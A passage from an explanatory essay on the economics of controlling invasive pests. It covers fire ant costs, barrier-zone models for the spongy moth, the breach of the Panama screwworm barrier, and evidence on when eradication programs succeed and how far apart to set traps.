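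Ants from neighbouring properties soon reinvade a single treated lawn, so some communities treat many properties together. Researchers have also imported natural enemies, because fire ant populations are five to ten times denser in the United States than in South America. Phorid flies lay eggs inside fire ants, and each larva moves into its host's head, which then falls off. The flies typically kill only 1–3% of a colony directly, but workers stop foraging when flies are around. Another import, the microscopic parasite *Thelohania solenopsae*, makes queens lay about 90% fewer eggs and reduces infected populations of multiple-queen colonies by about a third.

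Starting in 2001, the Agricultural Research Service (ARS), USDA's research arm, tested insecticide baits and natural enemies together on pastures in five states. Each site covered about 300 acres. Aircraft spread a mixture of two baits, each at half its normal rate, one to kill the ants within weeks and the other to stop the queens from producing new workers. In Florida, fire ant numbers fell by an average of 88% where researchers used both baits and natural enemies, and by 71% where they used only insecticide.

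The trials kept fire ants down by more than 80% for four to five years. Aubuchon and Vander Meer give the trial area as 8,896 hectares, but USDA-ARS's *Areawide Fire Ant Suppression Final Report* gives 3,600 acres, or 1,457 hectares. The larger figure is probably a conversion error, since multiplying 3,600 by 2.471 instead of dividing gives 8,896. Bait was still essential, and researchers had to reapply it because each treatment suppressed the ants for no more than ten months.

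The researchers also learned to use less bait. At a cemetery in Durant, Oklahoma, they set out pieces of hot dog and applied bait only if fire ants found at least 35% of them. In May 2005 the ants were on nearly 70% of the pieces. Three treatments over 13 months almost eliminated the fire ants. Applying bait only when the threshold is reached spares native ants, which then help keep fire ants from returning.

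The flies' effect outside the trials is harder to measure. Larry Gilbert, a biologist whose team established four species of the flies in Texas, thinks they have had a "damping effect" but acknowledges that drought or another factor could explain the change. Mounds are still everywhere in Austin, according to KEDT's *Fire ants wreaked havoc when they invaded Austin decades ago* (2026).

### The cost of living with the ant

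USDA-ARS estimates that fire ant damage and control cost $5.65 billion a year, or about $58 for each person in the affected areas. Households bear 65% of this cost and agriculture less than 8%. Campbell made a similar point in 1975 when he called the fire ant a "people pest".

The total includes $845 million for California, which had only limited infestations, because the economists assumed that the ants there would survive the state's attempt to eradicate them. Without California the total is about $4.8 billion, but the estimate is well over a decade old, so the same losses would cost more today. The usual figure for Texas, $1.2 billion a year, is even older. KEDT traces it to 1998.

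USDA-ARS also projects that areawide management could save $2.35 billion a year. The projection is crude because it applies the same 41.6% saving to every sector, from churches to airports. The report's estimate of the saving from the natural enemies alone is $195 million a year, or about 3.5% of the total cost. Even that estimate assumes costs fall in proportion to the number of ants.

Despite these losses, living with the ant is probably cheaper now than eradicating it. The eradication option that reviewers proposed for Australia in 2021 would cost about A$400–735 per hectare a year, assuming the area to clear is the program's operational area. At that rate, clearing the 149 million hectares infested in the United States would cost roughly A$60–110 billion a year, or US$40–73 billion at about two-thirds of a US dollar per Australian dollar. Ten years of that spending has a present value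 of at least US$320 billion at a 4% discount rate. Preventing US$5.65 billion in losses every year after that would be worth about US$95 billion today, so eradication would lose money even if it were certain to succeed.

Treating American pasture from the air should be much cheaper per hectare than treating Brisbane. But even at a tenth of the Australian cost, eradication would need between a one in three and a three in five chance of success to break even. Nothing in the campaign's history suggests the odds are that good. No existing bait is legal on every kind of land, and many owners would refuse treatment.

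The argument against living with fire ants is that the losses never end. At a 4% discount rate, losing $5.65 billion every year has a present value of $141 billion, and the total will grow if the ant reaches more people. The estimate excludes harm to wildlife. USDA-ARS counts more than 80 documented deaths from stings. Most of the savings from ending a federal program go to taxpayers, while families with ants in their yards have to keep buying bait. Living with the ant has also harmed other countries. Ships carried fire ants from the United States to Australia and Taiwan, and from there the ants reached China.

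These losses would have justified a much more determined effort while the range was small. Campbell estimated that three treatments cost no more than $2 an acre. At that price, treating all 26 million acres infested in 1959 would have cost $52 million, well under half of what the campaign had spent by 1975. A concentrated effort might still have failed, and mirex was not available until 1962, but there would have been far fewer colonies to kill.

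### Outlying infestations

American agencies still try to eradicate small populations far from the main range. Inspectors survey counties with no known infestations and treat any isolated ones they find, according to Texas A&M AgriLife (2011). For a first attempt, Texas A&M (2015) recommends spreading bait over the whole area two to four times a year for at least two or three years, which is far more treatment than most of the South received under the federal campaign.

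Even at this scale, eradication can fail. California began trying to eradicate fire ants in certain counties after finding infestations in October 1998, but the ants were still in the south of the state in 2013. One difficulty is knowing how long a colony has been there. In February 2013 Tennessee's state entomologist, Steve Powell, received a report of fire ants in Cumberland City, far north of the front. He guessed that they had floated there in the floods of May 2010, but a local cattle farmer said they had arrived earlier.

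## When eradication costs more than it saves

Eradicating fire ants from the United States would cost far more than it saves, because the ants already occupy so much land. When a pest occupies less land, a planner needs a rule for deciding whether to eradicate it, slow its spread or leave it alone. Sharov and Liebhold (1998) derived such a rule in *Bioeconomics of managing the spread of exotic pest species with barrier zones* and applied it to the spongy moth. In their model, a government chooses how fast the edge of the pest's range moves and pays more to slow it further.

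### The price of a slower front

In the simplest version, a pest advances along an endless strip of land of constant width. *C*(*v*) is the yearly cost, per kilometre of front, of holding the spread rate at *v*. *D* is the yearly damage per square kilometre the pest occupies, and *a* is the discount rate.

A square kilometre that the pest takes this year loses *D* dollars a year from then on. The present value of that endless loss is *D*/*a*, which at a 4% discount rate is $25 for every dollar of yearly damage. A front that moves *v* kilometres a year takes *v* square kilometres for each kilometre of its length. The yearly cost of the policy, per kilometre of front, is therefore

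*C*(*v*) + *vD*/*a*.

The best spread rate makes this sum as small as possible. At that rate, slowing the front slightly more would add as much to the program's cost as it would take off the damage:

d*C*/d*v* = −*D*/*a*.

The minus sign is there because the program costs less as *v* rises. The government should keep slowing the front until protecting one more square kilometre costs as much as the present value of all future damage there.

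For the spongy moth, Sharov and Liebhold estimated the cost in dollars as

*C*(*v*) = 64,150 − 16,040*v* + 15,200√(*v*² − 6.15*v* + 10).

The cost falls to zero at a spread rate of 21 kilometres a year, almost exactly the moth's rate after 1965. With damage of $380 per square kilometre a year and a 4% discount rate, *D*/*a* is $9,500. The table applies these numbers to several spread rates.

| Spread rate, km a year | Program cost per km of front | Present value of damage on newly infested land | Total |
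|---|---|---|---|
| 21 (no program) | $0 | $199,500 | $199,500 |
| 10 | $9,600 | $95,000 | $104,600 |
| 5 | $15,300 | $47,500 | $62,800 |
| 3.43 | $21,600 | $32,600 | $54,200 |
| 2 | $51,900 | $19,000 | $70,900 |
| 0 | $112,200 | $0 | $112,200 |

The best rate of spread is 3.43 kilometres a year. Slowing the front from 21 kilometres a year to 5 costs less than $1,000 for each square kilometre spared, but slowing it from 2 to 0 costs about $30,000. The cost probably rises so sharply because crews can get most of the early reduction by removing outlying colonies, but to go much below 3 kilometres a year, they have to treat the dense edge of the main population.

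Because the bend is so sharp, the answer changes little when the inputs change. At a 10% discount rate, the best spread rate is 4.08 kilometres a year. An earlier damage estimate, $1,120 per square kilometre, is almost three times as high and gives a best spread rate of 2.13 kilometres a year at a 4% discount rate and 3.32 at 10%. With that estimate and a 4% discount rate, the program would still aim to slow the moth, but it would cost about $48,000 per kilometre of front instead of $21,600.

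The paper's curve implies that slowing the front is the best policy on the strip when *D*/*a* is between about $850 and $30,800 per square kilometre. Below that range, even the cheapest treatments cost more than they save. Above it, pushing the front back is best. At a 4% discount rate, that requires damage of more than about $1,230 per square kilometre a year, and the higher damage estimate, $1,120, falls only about 10% short. At 3% the same estimate would be enough, so a planner who trusted it could switch from slowing the front to pushing it back because of a one-point change in the discount rate.

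Tobin's later budget figures provide a rough check on the cost curve. Over a 2,000-kilometre front, they give a cost of about $470 for each square kilometre spared, compared with about $1,050 from the 1998 curve for the same range of speeds. Both costs are far below the $9,500 benefit, so on these numbers a program that lets the moth advance 10 kilometres a year is too small. But neither estimate accounts for differences between Wisconsin forest and Ohio farmland.

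### Why there can be two good policies

On an endless strip the front never goes away, so the government can never stop paying. A real range has a limited area, so if crews push the front back far enough, they reach the middle, and both the damage and the program end.

This creates two low points in the total cost, one at a slow advance, as on the strip, and one at a fast retreat, which is expensive every year but soon over. A government that picks something in between, such as holding the front still, pays a high yearly cost and keeps paying it. The next table applies the same cost curve to two circular ranges, with radii of 100 and 300 kilometres, and gives the present value of all program costs and damage at a 4% discount rate.

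| Policy | Radius 100 km | Radius 300 km |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $19.9 billion | $28.5 billion |
| Slow the front to 3.43 km a year | $1.9 billion | $6.0 billion |
| Hold the front still | $2.1 billion | $8.0 billion |
| Push it back 20 km a year until none is left | $1.1 billion | $9.1 billion |

Eradication is the cheapest choice for the smaller range and the most expensive form of control for the larger one. Holding the front still is not the best choice for either range. Doing nothing costs too much in both cases because the calculation assumes that the moth keeps spreading forever over equally valuable land.

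Sharov and Liebhold compare the two low points and choose the lower. They find that at a 4% discount rate, a spongy moth colony is worth eradicating up to a radius of 195 kilometres, which is about the area of Pennsylvania. At 10%, the limit falls to 45 kilometres, about the area of Delaware. The simplified calculation behind the table gives a somewhat lower limit at 4%, about 170 kilometres.

The discount rate matters so much because eradication costs money now and slowing costs money later. At 10%, a dollar of damage 30 years from now counts for about 6 cents today, and at 4% it counts for about 31 cents. In the strip calculation, the same change moved the best speed by less than a kilometre a year. A planner can therefore be fairly sure how much to slow the spread of a large population and still be very unsure at what size to stop trying to eradicate a small one.

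Slowing the pest also stops being worthwhile once too little land is left to protect. Sharov (2004), in *Bioeconomics of Managing the Spread of Exotic Pest Species with Barrier Zones*, a later paper with the same title, reports that slowing still pays when a relatively small area remains uninfested. The limit is about 100 kilometres of uninfested land ahead of the front, based on the 1998 curve with a 4% discount rate. With 200 kilometres left, slowing the moth to 4 kilometres a year cuts the total cost by 23%. With 80 kilometres left, the moth would cross the remaining land in under four years without the program, and the program would cost more than the delay is worth.

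As the range grows, the best policy changes from eradication to slowing the spread, and finally to doing nothing. It changes in the same order as the damage per square kilometre falls or the discount rate rises.

### Eradication compared with doing nothing

Sometimes slowing a pest isn't practical, as with the emerald ash borer, whose new colonies are so hard to find. The choice is then between clearing the whole range and leaving it. Suppose the pest occupies a circle of radius *x* on an open plain and would spread at *v* kilometres a year. After *t* years it would occupy π(*x* + *vt*)² square kilometres. Adding up the discounted damage over all future years and dividing by the area occupied today gives the value of clearing one square kilometre. If clearing it costs *E*, eradication is worthwhile when

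*D*(1/*a* + 2*v*/(*a*²*x*) + 2*v*²/(*a*³*x*²)) > *E*.

The first term is the damage on land the pest already has. The other two are the damage on land it would take later, and they are large when the range is small. For the circle described at the start, with a radius of 10 kilometres and a spread rate of 5 kilometres a year, damage of $380 per square kilometre and a 4% discount rate give the following amounts:

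- $9,500 for the land already infested
- $237,500 from the second term
- $2.97 million from the third

Clearing a square kilometre is therefore worth about $3.2 million, almost all of it from preventing future damage elsewhere. If the pest spread twice as fast, the value would be $12.4 million. At the original speed and a 10% discount rate, it would be only $232,000.

Faster spread strengthens the case for eradication because each infested square kilometre turns into many more, so removing the pest early prevents more damage. Olson and Roy (2003), in *The Economics of Controlling a Biological Invasion*, reach the same conclusion with a different model. They contrast pests with fish stocks, which are worth conserving when they grow faster than the discount rate because they yield more fish later.

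The argument has two limits. A real plain has edges, so once a pest is fast enough to fill the available land within a few years, extra speed adds little damage. Clearing also takes time, and a faster pest spreads further before crews finish. *E* therefore rises with *v*, although the formula treats the two as independent.

The test can also mislead a planner who has a third choice, slowing the spread. The steep end of the spongy moth curve implies that clearing land quickly costs about $31,200 per square kilometre. At that cost and a 4% discount rate, eradication would be better than doing nothing for ranges with a radius of up to about 770 kilometres, but better than slowing the moth only up to 195 kilometres. A planner who left out slowing would therefore choose eradication for ranges up to 15 times too large in area.

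For Australia's fire ants, the test's result depends heavily on how fast unmanaged ants would spread, which is disputed. At the midpoint of the reviewers' estimates, eradication would cost A$425 million a year. Over ten years, at a 4% discount rate, that comes to about A$460,000 per square kilometre of the operational area. The reviewers also forecast nearly A$2 billion in damage a year, or about A$260 per square kilometre if averaged over the continent. On those figures, eradication is better than doing nothing if unmanaged ants would advance more than about 11 kilometres a year, or 15 if their range is a half-circle against the coast.

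Eradication fails the test by a wide margin if the ants spread at 4.9 kilometres a year, their average under the program, but passes easily at 21, the average for their American relatives between 1930 and 1975. Assuming that damage is spread evenly understates the benefit of eradication, because the ants are in and around a city of more than two million people and would reach other coastal towns long before the desert, so the true threshold is probably lower than 11 kilometres a year. Still, the case for the program depends much more on how far the ants would travel in soil and hay without movement rules than on the exact price of bait.

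### Where a front can be stopped

Sharov and Liebhold conclude that stopping a pest's advancing front can be the best policy only where a natural barrier limits its spread. This follows from the cost rule, even though many governments have tried to stop such fronts.

On a strip of constant width, the trade-off is the same wherever the front stands. If sparing one more square kilometre is worth the cost, the government should keep pushing the front back, because the next kilometre will be worth it too. If it isn't, the government should let the front advance slowly. Holding the front in place makes sense only if the costs and benefits are exactly equal. In a small circular range, each step back also shortens the front, so a government willing to pay to hold it there has even more reason to continue to eradication.

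A bottleneck changes this, because holding the front is cheapest where the land is narrowest. By the spongy moth curve, holding one kilometre of front still costs $112,200 a year forever, or $2.8 million today at 4%. Suppose the land beyond the bottleneck widens by 1% for each kilometre the pest advances. Each kilometre of advance then adds about $28,000 to the later cost of holding each kilometre of front, plus $9,500 in damage per square kilometre. The total, about $37,500, is more than the $30,800 it costs to win the land back, so the government should push the pest back to the bottleneck. On the other side, where the land narrows as the pest advances, each kilometre of advance saves $28,000 and costs $9,500, so the government should let the pest advance until it reaches the bottleneck.

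The economists Rebecca Epanchin-Niell and James Wilen reached a related result in 2012 with a model that lets a planner vary control across a two-dimensional landscape. They found that it can be worthwhile to reshape an invasion, or use features of the landscape, to reduce its exposed edge and lower the long-run cost of containment. The best plan also focuses on the directions in which the pest would do the most damage.

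That second point suggests an exception to the 1998 rule. If damage per square kilometre rises sharply at some line, such as where desert meets orchards, it can be worth defending the orchards but not clearing the desert. It could then make sense to hold the front at that line, even on a strip of constant width. A national border can have the same effect if a government counts only the damage on its own side. The rule against holding a front in place therefore applies to land of roughly uniform value, managed by someone who counts all the losses.

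#### The screwworm barrier in Panama

The New World screwworm shows both the value of a bottleneck and a weakness in the model. The screwworm is a fly that lays its eggs in the wounds of living animals, and its larvae eat the flesh. *The Fall and Rise of Screwworm* (Potter, 2026) reports that a 1935 government survey found more than 1.2 million infestations and 180,000 dead livestock in Texas alone. Government programs fight the screwworm by breeding the flies in a factory, sterilising them and dropping them from aircraft. A female mates only once, so if she mates with a sterile male, none of her eggs hatch.

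The United States declared the screwworm eradicated in 1966, but large outbreaks continued through the 1970s. *Morphological and Molecular Characterizations of Cochliomyia hominivorax* dates the eradication to 1982. Flies from the south could keep crossing the border with Mexico, which is about 3,100 kilometres long. The United States and its partners therefore pushed the fly through Mexico and Central America to the narrowest part of the continent instead of defending the border. According to the National Agricultural Library's *Extending Eradication*, American officials concluded in 1991 that the Darién Gap, the jungle between the Panama Canal and Colombia, would be the most effective and cost-efficient barrier zone.

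Holding the barrier in Panama took far fewer flies than clearing the countries to its north. *An Overview of the Components of AW-IPM Campaigns* reports that up to 115 million flies a week were dropped while crews were clearing Guatemala, and about 120 million a week each for Honduras and Nicaragua. APHIS reports that the factory in Panama later produced only 20 million a week to maintain the barrier. *An early female lethal system of the New World screwworm* puts the cost of rearing at about $1 per 1,000 insects, which would come to around $1 million a year for the barrier. Aircraft, inspectors and the factory itself cost much more than that, but savings in the cleared areas were an estimated $1.3 billion a year, so the barrier was well worth its cost while it held.

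The screwworm barrier in Panama held for about two decades. In late February 2023, officials in Darién province faced about 800 cases, according to Reuters' *How the US was left exposed to the flesh-eating screwworm* (2026). That April, the joint US-Panamanian commission that runs the barrier decided to raise production to 100 million sterile flies a week, which took 19 months. By then the screwworm had reached southern Mexico, and a Panamanian official told Reuters that the authorities already knew 100 million was not enough.

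On June 3, 2026, APHIS's *USDA Confirms Presence of New World Screwworm in the United States* announced a case in a three-week-old calf in Zavala County, Texas. The fly had spread more than 3,000 kilometres from eastern Panama in a little over three years. By November 12 there were 128 confirmed cases in Texas, New Mexico and Arizona (Kite, 2026, *USDA reports sharp spike in New World screwworm infestations*). At the end of November the fly was still spreading and sterile flies were still in short supply (Davies, 2026, *New World screwworm spreads across Southwest as shortage of sterile flies*). The outbreak is far larger further south, with more than 209,400 animal cases in Central America and Mexico by October (Gibbs, 2026, *Flesh-eating screwworm cases surge across U.S. southwest*).

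Mexico and Panama now produce about 150 million sterile flies a week. The campaign of the 1960s used 500 million, and experts recommend the same number for confining the fly to the south of Panama, which is 25 times what the barrier used when it was working. In February 2026 the commission moved its releases to the Texas-Mexico border. It had too few flies to clear Mexico, so it was trying to hold a front many times wider than Panama's with a few times as many flies. The 1998 model would predict that this is poor value, except as a way to delay the damage.

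The US government may have delayed the fly's arrival somewhat. An official at the US Department of Agriculture said that "all models" had shown the fly arriving in 2025 and that the government had been able to "buy time", though officials have an interest in describing an arrival that way. The United States had also closed the border to Mexican cattle for more than 15 months from May 2025, and the cost of that closure has to be weighed against the value of any delay.

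In March 2026 the government awarded a $610 million contract for a fly factory in Texas. An adviser to the agriculture secretary said another $250 million had moved the opening up from the autumn of 2027 to April 1. At the old estimate of $1.3 billion in yearly savings, half a year is worth about $650 million, so the extra $250 million is reasonable if the earlier opening ends the outbreak that much sooner.

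A bottleneck may still be the right place to stop a pest, but the cost curve omits an important factor, the yearly risk of a breach. The model assumes that a government that pays *C*(0) will keep the front still, whereas in Panama that spending kept it still only in most years.

Spare capacity would have been cheap by comparison. Rearing an extra 80 million flies a week, at $1 per 1,000, would cost about $4 million a year. If a breach costs $1.3 billion a year for five years, that spending would pay for itself if it lowered the yearly chance of a breach by a tenth of a percentage point. At ten times the price, a reduction of one percentage point would be enough.

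More sterile flies might not have prevented this breach, however. *Flesh-eating screwworm has reached the US* (Saltman, 2026) attributes the comeback to organised crime. If smugglers truck infested cattle north, the larvae cross the barrier inside their hosts, and sterile flies can act only on the adults that emerge on the other side. Stopping that kind of movement requires road inspections as well as aerial releases of sterile flies.

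#### Barriers in the laboratory

A single barrier gives planners only one result to learn from. In *The role of barrier zones in controlling invasive species*, White and Hastings therefore tested barrier zones on confused flour beetles, a pest of stored grain, in 96 small artificial landscapes. Each was a row of six boxes of flour joined by small holes. Every population started in the first box with the eggs of 75 adults. In each generation, the researchers opened the holes for 48 hours, counted the beetles and removed a set share from certain boxes. The experiment ran for four generations, or 24 weeks.

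Removing 75% of the beetles from the first box alone did little to stop the spread. Widening the zone generally helped more than removing a larger share of the beetles within it, although a three-box zone was not much better than a two-box zone. Even so, beetles reached the last box in at least one landscape under every treatment, including those that removed every beetle the researchers found in the zone. They also failed to reach it in at least one landscape under every treatment, including no control.

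Low-effort programs gave the most variable results. Total population size varied about 30% more between landscapes with a small zone and light removal than between those with a large zone and heavy removal. A low-effort barrier can therefore look successful for years by luck. It is reasonable to worry about this with any barrier that has never faced a surge, though the experiment used beetles in a row of boxes, which could not spread by truck or in cattle.

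### When the last few are the most expensive

The calculations so far assume that each square kilometre costs the same to clear. Olson and Roy drop that assumption, citing evidence that removing the last 1–10% of an invasion can cost as much as removing the first 90–99%. If that doubled the cost of clearing spongy moths, eradication would be better than doing nothing only for invasions with a radius of up to about 420 kilometres, down from 770.

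In their model, each year begins with an invasion of size *y*. The government removes an amount *r*, and what is left grows before the next year begins. The government chooses how much to remove each year so as to minimise

Σ *δ*<sup>*t*</sup>[*C*(*r<sub>t</sub>*, *y<sub>t</sub>*) + *D*(*y<sub>t</sub>* − *r<sub>t</sub>*)],

where *δ* is the value today of a dollar next year, *C* is now the cost of removal and *D* is the damage from whatever remains. The important change is that the cost of removal can depend on the size of the invasion as well as on the amount removed. Control today then has two effects on the future. It reduces later damage, but it also leaves a smaller population whose members may be more expensive to find and kill.

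If the cost of removal depends only on the amount removed, as with some chemical treatments, the invasion moves steadily towards either eradication or some stable size, and if eradication is the best choice for an invasion of one size, it is also the best choice for any smaller one. That supports setting a single size above which a government stops trying to eradicate.

If removal becomes much cheaper per insect as the population grows, there may no longer be a single switching point. The best plan may be to let a small invasion grow for a while before attacking it, or even to repeat that cycle. Suppose clearing a weed from a small pond costs $100,000 this year, nearly all of it for draining and searching, and would cost $102,000 next year after the weed has doubled. At a 4% discount rate, next year's cost is equivalent to about $98,100 today. Waiting would save about $1,900, provided the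 weed does less damage than that in the meantime and doesn't escape the pond.

Few spreading pests meet those conditions. The cost of clearing moths or ants rises with the area they occupy, and an extra year of growth usually expands that area by much more than 4%. Olson and Roy also assume that an eradicated pest never returns and that the government knows the size of the invasion. Their result is better read as a reason not to spend small sums every year without ever eliminating the pest, which is roughly what the American mirex campaign did for 16 years.

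### Where to spend the money

The 1998 model gives a budget for each kilometre of front but doesn't identify which land to treat. Sharov's 2004 version partly fills that gap. It uses the way isolated colonies start and grow beyond the front to estimate the cost of slowing the spread. A planner can then work out the cost curve for a new pest from trap data, without first running a program for several years.

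In *Optimizing the use of suppression zones for containment of invasive species*, Lampert and Liebhold (2023) let the amount of treatment vary from place to place and search for the cheapest pattern. Often the best plan is to eradicate the pest wherever it appears on land it has not yet invaded, which is what Slow the Spread does. The inner edge of the program's action area therefore separates land where crews try to kill every moth from land where they accept the moth's presence.

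Under some conditions, the cheapest plan adds a suppression zone between the two. Crews in this zone reduce the population without trying to eliminate it, so that fewer insects leave to found new colonies. Whether this saves money depends on how the species breeds and moves. Spongy moth outbreaks push the front forward, so thinning dense populations near the edge might prevent some colonies that crews would otherwise have to find and treat one at a time.

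## Finding the population before it is too large

The calculations so far assume that a government knows where the pest is and how much land it occupies. But the size of an invasion at the start of a program depends largely on how long it went unnoticed. Results from several hundred past programs suggest that how easily a pest can be detected often determines whether eradication can succeed, even before cost becomes the main issue.

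### What past programs have in common

The largest set of results covers insects and other arthropods. Tobin, Kean and colleagues (2013), in *Determinants of successful arthropod eradication programs*, collected 672 programs against 130 species in 91 countries, dating from 1890 to 2010. Of these, 395 succeeded, 110 failed, and 167 were still running or had an unknown outcome. That means 78% of the programs with a known outcome succeeded.

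Tobin and colleagues classed most species as either easy or hard to detect. A species generally counted as easy if a sensitive survey tool existed for it, such as a trap with a lure that attracts only that species. The odds of success were 8.1 times as high for the easy species, while a tenfold increase in infested area lowered the odds by a factor of only 1.3. Suppose a program against a hard-to-detect pest has a 50% chance of success. The chance would be about 57% if the infestation were a tenth of the size, and about 89% if the pest were instead easy to detect.

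Among the 141 programs with adequate cost data, failed programs cost about as much as successful ones of the same size. This suggests that many failures had causes other than a lack of money. It doesn't prove that budgets are unimportant, because a program abandoned early and one that succeeds quickly can both be cheap.

Eradication programs succeeded least often against insects that feed inside wood or under bark, as the ash borer does. The odds of success were 14.6 times lower than for insects that eat leaves or fruit, whose damage people can see. Programs against moths and flies succeeded 86–87% of the time, compared with 59% for beetles. Detection may not explain the whole difference, because there are also more specialised ways to control moths and flies, such as mating disruption and sterile males. In North America, the number of programs against the spongy moth rose sharply after chemists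 identified and synthesised the female's scent.

Success also seemed to depend on how people first found the infestation. The odds of success were 26.8 times higher when a targeted trap found the pest than when inspectors found it by searching host plants or risky sites such as nurseries. Programs that began with a report from the public or a catch in a general-purpose trap also did better than those that began with a search. But these differences disappeared when Tobin and colleagues left out the spongy moth and the Mediterranean fruit fly, which made up 19% of the programs. Programs against easily detected species still did better, so there is better evidence for a good lure than for any particular way of organising a survey.

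In *When are eradication campaigns successful?* (2012), Pluess, Cannon and colleagues found a lower success rate than Tobin and colleagues did, 49% among 136 campaigns against invertebrates, plants and plant diseases. About two-thirds of the gap arises because Pluess, Cannon and colleagues counted unfinished campaigns as failures. Tobin and colleagues' rate would have been 59% if they had done the same.

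Pluess and colleagues tested four factors that might affect whether eradication succeeds, and only the size of the infestation had a clear effect. National campaigns, which usually dealt with more than ten separate infestations, succeeded 32% of the time, compared with about 57% for the rest. Part of this difference may come from counting unfinished campaigns as failures, since large campaigns tend to take longer.

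Islands had no advantage over mainland sites, and neither advance planning nor a fast reaction had a clear effect. The result on reaction time is weak evidence against the importance of early detection, because Pluess and colleagues often didn't know when a pest had arrived and had to measure from its first record. In those cases, they were measuring how quickly officials acted after the discovery, and 74% of all the campaigns began within a year. Tobin and colleagues report that a later analysis of 173 campaigns by Pluess's group found that reaction time mattered.

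Size has a much sharper effect on weed eradication. In California, Rejmánek and Pitcairn found in 2002 that eradication was usually possible for infestations smaller than one hectare. Between one and 1,000 hectares, a quarter to a third of attempts succeeded, and above 1,000 hectares success was very unlikely with the usual resources. Whether crews can clear a site also depends partly on how long the plant stays detectable and how often they check for it, according to *Elimination of plants at the site scale*, a summary from the European and Mediterranean Plant Protection Organization (EPPO).

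Hoffmann et al. (2016) counted 144 successes among 316 campaigns against ants. Ants have since reinvaded part of the land cleared in the largest successful campaign, at the Port of Brisbane. The other 143 covered an average of only about 8 hectares each.

### Biases in the records

These success rates cover only programs that governments chose to attempt and somebody recorded. Agencies may be reluctant to publicise failures, which would make the rates too high. Simberloff has argued the opposite, that failures become notorious and successes go unnoticed. Pluess and colleagues' sample also includes 21 campaigns entirely in protected sites such as glasshouses, where eradication is probably easier than in a forest.

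Governments choose which eradications to attempt, and their choices can hide how much a factor affects success. Tobin and colleagues found that climate had no effect, but only because governments rarely try to eradicate a pest from a climate that doesn't suit it. In 95% of the programs the researchers could check, the climate matched that of the pest's native range. These choices may also hide the effect of area. If governments attempt large eradications only against pests that are unusually easy to remove, the true effect of a tenfold increase in area is greater than a factor of 1.3.

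Sensitive traps may create the opposite bias by detecting populations that would have died out anyway. According to Tobin (2013), New Zealand caught one male of *Lymantria umbrosa*, a relative of the spongy moth, in 2003 and responded by spraying 12.5 square kilometres weekly for eight weeks. If no more moths turn up afterwards, the program counts as a success, even if there was never a breeding population.

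The gap between the effects of detectability and area is therefore probably smaller than in the raw figures. But bias is unlikely to explain all of it, because area would have to increase tenfold eight times to lower the odds as much as having a hard-to-detect species does.

### Spending on traps or on treatment

Setting more traps costs more, but it finds colonies while they are smaller and cheaper to remove. In *The Cost of Slowing the Spread of the Gypsy Moth*, Mayo, Straka and Leonard (2003) calculated the costs of trapping and treatment in the Slow the Spread pilot project from 1993 to 1995. A trap cost about $50, and treatment cost about $28 an acre ($6,900 a square kilometre).

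Suppose ten new colonies start each year in 10,000 square kilometres of forest. For simplicity, assume that traps find each colony when it has grown to the area covered by one trap, and that crews treat exactly that area once.

| Distance between traps | Size of colony when found | Traps, per year | Treatment, per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 1 km² | $500,000 | $69,000 | $569,000 |
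| 2 km | 4 km² | $125,000 | $276,000 | $401,000 |
| 3 km | 9 km² | $56,000 | $621,000 | $677,000 |
| 5 km | 25 km² | $20,000 | $1,725,000 | $1,745,000 |

The cheapest trap spacing is about 1.6 kilometres, at which traps and treatment each cost about $186,000. Halving or doubling that spacing raises the total cost to about $790,000. Setting the traps too far apart is the more expensive mistake, because it also gives colonies more time to do damage, which isn't included in the table.

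Bogich, Liebhold and Shea (2008), in *To sample or eradicate?*, used a fuller model to calculate the best trap density for isolated spongy moth colonies when a program must find and eradicate every colony by a set date. The best density depends mainly on how fast colonies grow. It is low for very slow growth, because colonies stay small and cheap to remove even if crews find them late. It is also low for very fast growth, because colonies soon become large enough for a sparse grid to detect. Moderate growth calls for the most traps, because colonies become expensive to remove before a sparse grid is likely to detect them.

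Two US states used far more traps than the model recommended. Bogich and colleagues suggest that the states were risk-averse. The states may also have wanted to prevent damage to forests, while the model balances the cost of detection against the cost of eradication. The Slow the Spread pilot project also favored searching, spending 59% of its money on trapping and 28% on treatment, although some of its traps were also used to measure the moth's spread.

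Sharov, Liebhold and Roberts (1998), in *Optimizing the use of barrier zones to slow the spread*, concluded that trap density and treatment should both decrease with distance from the front. One reason is that colonies may start less often farther out. In the simplified sum above, if they start only a quarter as often there, the best trap spacing widens from 1.6 kilometres to 2.3. Slow the Spread also spaces its traps more widely in the farther half of its action area. In the 1998 model, all the trapping and treatment cost less than a quarter of the expected benefits over 25 years.

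Homans, Haight and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *Optimal Strategies for Detecting Invasive Pests in a Forest Landscape*. In their example, the best search effort is about 50% higher where the front will arrive in 30 years than where it will arrive in 10, because early discovery prevents more years of damage. Once a place is far enough away for eradication to be worthwhile, extra distance does not change the best search effort. But their model starts with a colony of the same size at every distance, so it ignores that distant colonies are rarer. The best grid depends on whether the number of colonies falls with distance faster than the value of finding each one rises.

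Homans and colleagues also show that searching too little can be expensive. They modelled oak wilt, a fungal disease that often kills red oaks, in Minnesota woodlots where a government agency pays for the initial search and landowners pay for the rest.

| Initial search | Landowners' costs | Total |
|---|---|---|
| $6.25 million | $28.6 million | $34.9 million |
| $6.5 million | $16.3 million | $22.8 million |
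| $7 million | $9.1 million | $16.1 million |
| $7.5 million | $7.2 million | $14.7 million |

In modelled costs, the first extra $250,000 of searching saves about $12 million overall, while the last $500,000 saves only $1.4 million. An agency that looks only at its own budget might therefore search too little.

Searching can also be worthwhile for pests that are hard to detect. Epanchin-Niell et al. (2013) estimated that the best program for finding new wood borers and bark beetles would use about 10,000 traps a year for 30 years, at a present value of $54 million. Its benefits exceeded its costs in every scenario they considered. Epanchin-Niell's *Cost-efficient Surveillance Allocation Tool (CESAT)* describes a related model that APHIS received in 2019 to help it divide its survey budget.

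### How long a pest can go unseen

The open-plain test, which compares eradication with doing nothing, can show how long a detection lag a planner can afford. If a patch spreads at *v* kilometres a year for *T* years before anyone finds it, its radius is *vT*. With that radius in the test, eradication is worthwhile when

*D*(1/*a* + 2/(*a*²*T*) + 2/(*a*³*T*²)) > *E*.

As before, *D* is yearly damage per square kilometre, *a* is the discount rate and *E* is the cost of clearing a square kilometre. The limit on how long a pest can spread unseen and still be worth clearing does not depend on its speed. A pest that spreads twice as fast has twice the radius when someone finds it, but the largest radius worth clearing is also twice as large.

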